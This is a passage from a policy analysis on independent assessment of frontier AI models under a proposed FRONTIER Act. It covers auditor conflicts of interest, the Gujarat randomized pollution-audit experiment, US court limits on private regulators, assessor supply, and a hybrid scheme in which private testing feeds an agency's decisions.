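An auditor hired on December 31 could start work a month before the company has settled the standards for its controls. The board committee might also hold its first review before the auditor has found anything. None of this involves grading a model, so an auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as designed even if the company has placed a dangerous model at too low a level.

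### When the assessed company pays

An assessor that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to judge it leniently. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem in its rules for a separate annual audit. A developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The bill's section on IVOs has no such explicit rules, though the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding.

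The requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry is also hard to interpret, because AI developers would be its clients. A strict reading would disqualify every firm as soon as it signed a contract with a developer. The Under Secretary would probably have to allow fees for verification and restrict other business, such as consulting.

Even a fixed fee leaves the developer free to choose its assessor. Suppose three honest, competent assessors each have a 20% chance of wrongly giving a particular dangerous model the lower level. If somebody picks one of them at random, the chance of that mistake is 20%. If the developer can find out how each would rule and hires the most lenient, the chance is

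1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

With five assessors to choose from, it is 67%. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they all used the same tests, they would often make the same mistakes, and the developer would gain less by shopping around.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not hide an unfavorable report, because the IVO would send it to the developer and the government at the same time. But the developer could sound out several IVOs before hiring one. The bill sets no minimum contract length, so the developer could also replace an IVO it found too strict.

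### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have needed a yearly outside audit, which for many meant one by a certified private firm. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. That was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the pollution samples, so some auditors probably never took them.

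Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 received the reform by random draw and 240 kept the old system. The reform had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
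- **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

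Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
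| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | About 5% of readings |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of the particle readings as above the limit, while the back-checkers found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the reformed one, so the improvement came at least partly from changing auditors' incentives, rather than only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

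The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

Almost all of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

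The researchers tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

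### Whether the result carries over to AI

The FRONTIER Act adopts little of the Gujarat reform.

| Gujarat reform | IVO scheme |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | No. The developer chooses its IVO |
| Flat payment from a central fund | No. The developer hires the IVO, and the bill creates no fund |
| Random back-checks | Partly. The Under Secretary may order another assessment to reproduce the findings, but does not have to |
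| Pay for accuracy | No. An inaccurate IVO risks its licence but earns no bonus for accuracy |

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, though they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market where companies hire their own auditors. Frontier AI differs from textile factories in several important ways.

A pollution reading is right or wrong, within a margin of error, but a low score on an AI test may only reflect weak elicitation. If a second assessor finds an ability the first one missed, the first clearly made a mistake, but if both find nothing, they may have used the same weak method. Paying assessors to agree with back-checks could therefore encourage them to copy one another. It would be safer to pay a bonus for finding a dangerous ability that others then confirm.

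AI models are easier to back-check than factories in one respect, because a developer can store the exact weights that the assessor tested and a back-checker can test them again months later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a later reading can differ from an honest auditor's.

Random assignment would be harder with AI developers. Gujarat's auditors visited each plant for about one day in each of three seasons. An AI assessor may need months to learn a company's systems, and assigning a new assessor for every model would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. An agency could randomly assign an assessor to each developer every two or three years.

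Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution where the regulator punished them, but the FRONTIER Act sets no specific penalty for ignoring an IVO's recommendation. More honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour very little unless an agency used them to set binding safety levels.

The Gujarat auditors were also unusually bad, so they had a lot of room to improve. There is no evidence that organisations such as METR invent results. They face subtler pressure, because they have depended on developers' goodwill for access and some developers have sought control over what they publish. A legal right of access would change that, but a central fund would not. The FRONTIER Act would entitle IVOs to see a developer's "systems", which an IVO could read as including the model itself, though the developer might disagree.

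### Whether a private firm can assign a binding level

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could only recommend corrections, and the Secretary of Commerce alone could issue an emergency order. Congress could try to let IVOs assign binding levels, but the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give private bodies.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let private boards propose coal prices, because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

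The court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, finding that the non-profit only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. It did so even though the FCC's rules treat the proposed figures as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

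Licensed private assessors could run into legal trouble if they were able to shut a company down on their own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that most US brokerage firms must join. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped it from expelling a firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but the court thought the firm was likely to win its argument that a private body cannot put a company out of business without government review.

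An IVO could therefore safely propose a level, as long as an agency could change it before it took effect. If the level bound the developer as soon as the IVO announced it, it would be open to challenge, particularly if it blocked a launch. The same problem would arise if the Commerce Department used its power to make corrections mandatory by ordering developers to obey whatever their IVO recommended. In an emergency, an agency could adopt the IVO's proposal within a day, so little time would be lost and the government would still make the decision.

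US law gives private laboratories some say over what companies can sell. For example, makers of many children's products must have them tested by an approved laboratory. But the laboratory has little discretion because it applies published limits, such as a maximum amount of lead. An assessor would have much more discretion in deciding whether an AI model gives novices "serious help" with a weapon.

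In Europe, private "notified bodies" issue the certificates that makers of many medical devices need before they can sell them. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. EU rules now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Europe could legally let private firms assign safety levels to AI models, but it would have to solve the same problem of inspectors depending on the companies they inspect.

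### How many assessors there are

Few organisations could apply for a licence today, and the best-known ones specialise. METR tests models for autonomy, Irregular for hacking ability, SecureBio for biological risks and Apollo Research for deception. An IVO would have to cover all the catastrophic risks in the bill. It could subcontract to specialists, but it would stay responsible for their work, and they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

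Those rules could exclude some of the most experienced people. Developers have hired or invited most of the leading evaluators to test their models. The accord will add to these ties, because six companies are now looking for auditors. A firm that takes one of these contracts in December 2026 might later have to persuade the Under Secretary that it is independent enough for a licence. Large accounting firms have the staff and experience to check a company's procedures, but they would have to recruit people who can draw out a model's abilities. Many of these firms also already sell services to technology companies.

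Competition also uses up scarce specialists. The Institute for Progress has costed an "equipped" government centre with about 185 staff. If three competing IVOs each kept a full set of biologists, hackers and machine learning researchers, they would need more people than one centre doing the same work. But random assignment would make little difference with only one or two IVOs.

Having few IVOs would also make the threat of revoking a licence weaker. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron, only four big accounting firms remained to audit the largest US companies, and regulators have since had reason to avoid losing another. If two IVOs served six developers and one lost its licence, the other would have to take on all of that IVO's clients, or some developers would have no verifier. An Under Secretary might prefer to overlook bad work rather than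 risk that.

Duflo and colleagues write that a concentrated market may help, because a firm with a valuable reputation has more to lose from a dishonest report. But they add that recent US history suggests reputation is not enough without government oversight.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. These reports would reveal any shortage of IVOs but would not fix it. The government could increase supply by paying for training, sharing its tests, or licensing some IVOs to assess only one danger, so that a small biology laboratory would not also need to assess hacking.

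### Private testing with a government decision

A hybrid would let private firms do most of the testing and leave the level to an agency. It could work as follows:

1. The agency publishes the scale of levels and the minimum tests for each danger.
2. Developers pay a compulsory levy into a fund, and the fund pays the assessors.
3. The agency draws an assessor for each developer at random from the licensed firms that have no conflict of interest, for a term of two or three years.
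4. The assessor tests each new model and sends its results and a proposed level to the agency and the developer at the same time.
5. The agency's own staff repeat some of the tests on the same weights.
6. The agency assigns the level and publishes its reasons, along with the level that the assessor proposed.

The back-checks would need a different design from Gujarat's. If three assessors tested 24 models a year and the agency rechecked 20% of them, each assessor would be checked only once or twice a year, which is too few times to tell a lenient assessor from an unlucky one. The agency should instead repeat a random selection of tests on every model, which would also make it harder for a developer to predict what the agency will check.

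Publishing both the assessor's proposed level and the agency's final level would protect each side's independence. If the agency lowered a proposed level because the White House pressed it to favour a company, the public would see the change and could judge the agency's reasons. If an assessor often proposed levels that were too low, the agency could use that record when deciding whether to renew the assessor's licence.

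| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agency tests and assigns | One body is responsible | It must hire scarce specialists on government pay |
| IVOs assign | Private firms can pay more and recruit faster | US courts might not let their levels bind developers |
| IVOs test and the agency assigns | The agency needs fewer specialists, and each side can check the other | The handover takes time, and the agency may approve whatever it receives |

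The last of these weaknesses is serious because an agency without enough technical staff could not tell a careful report from a careless one and would be tempted to approve both. The agency would still need its own experts on each danger, though fewer than if it did all the testing. The Institute for Progress's "limited" centre, with about 57 people, may be a reasonable size for the job, but CAISI's staff of 20 to 30 is probably too small.

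The agency could keep the handover short by following the tests as they happen. Its staff could see results each day and start their own checks before the assessor finished. The government would still run the classified nuclear tests itself.

The FRONTIER Act already contains several parts of this hybrid, including licences, simultaneous reports and a power to order repeat assessments. Congress would have to add a common scale, random assignment, a central fund and an agency with the authority to assign levels. The first three could begin as a voluntary extension of the White House accord. The six companies could pay into one fund and let a neutral body assign their auditors at random, although a company that disliked its auditor could still withdraw.
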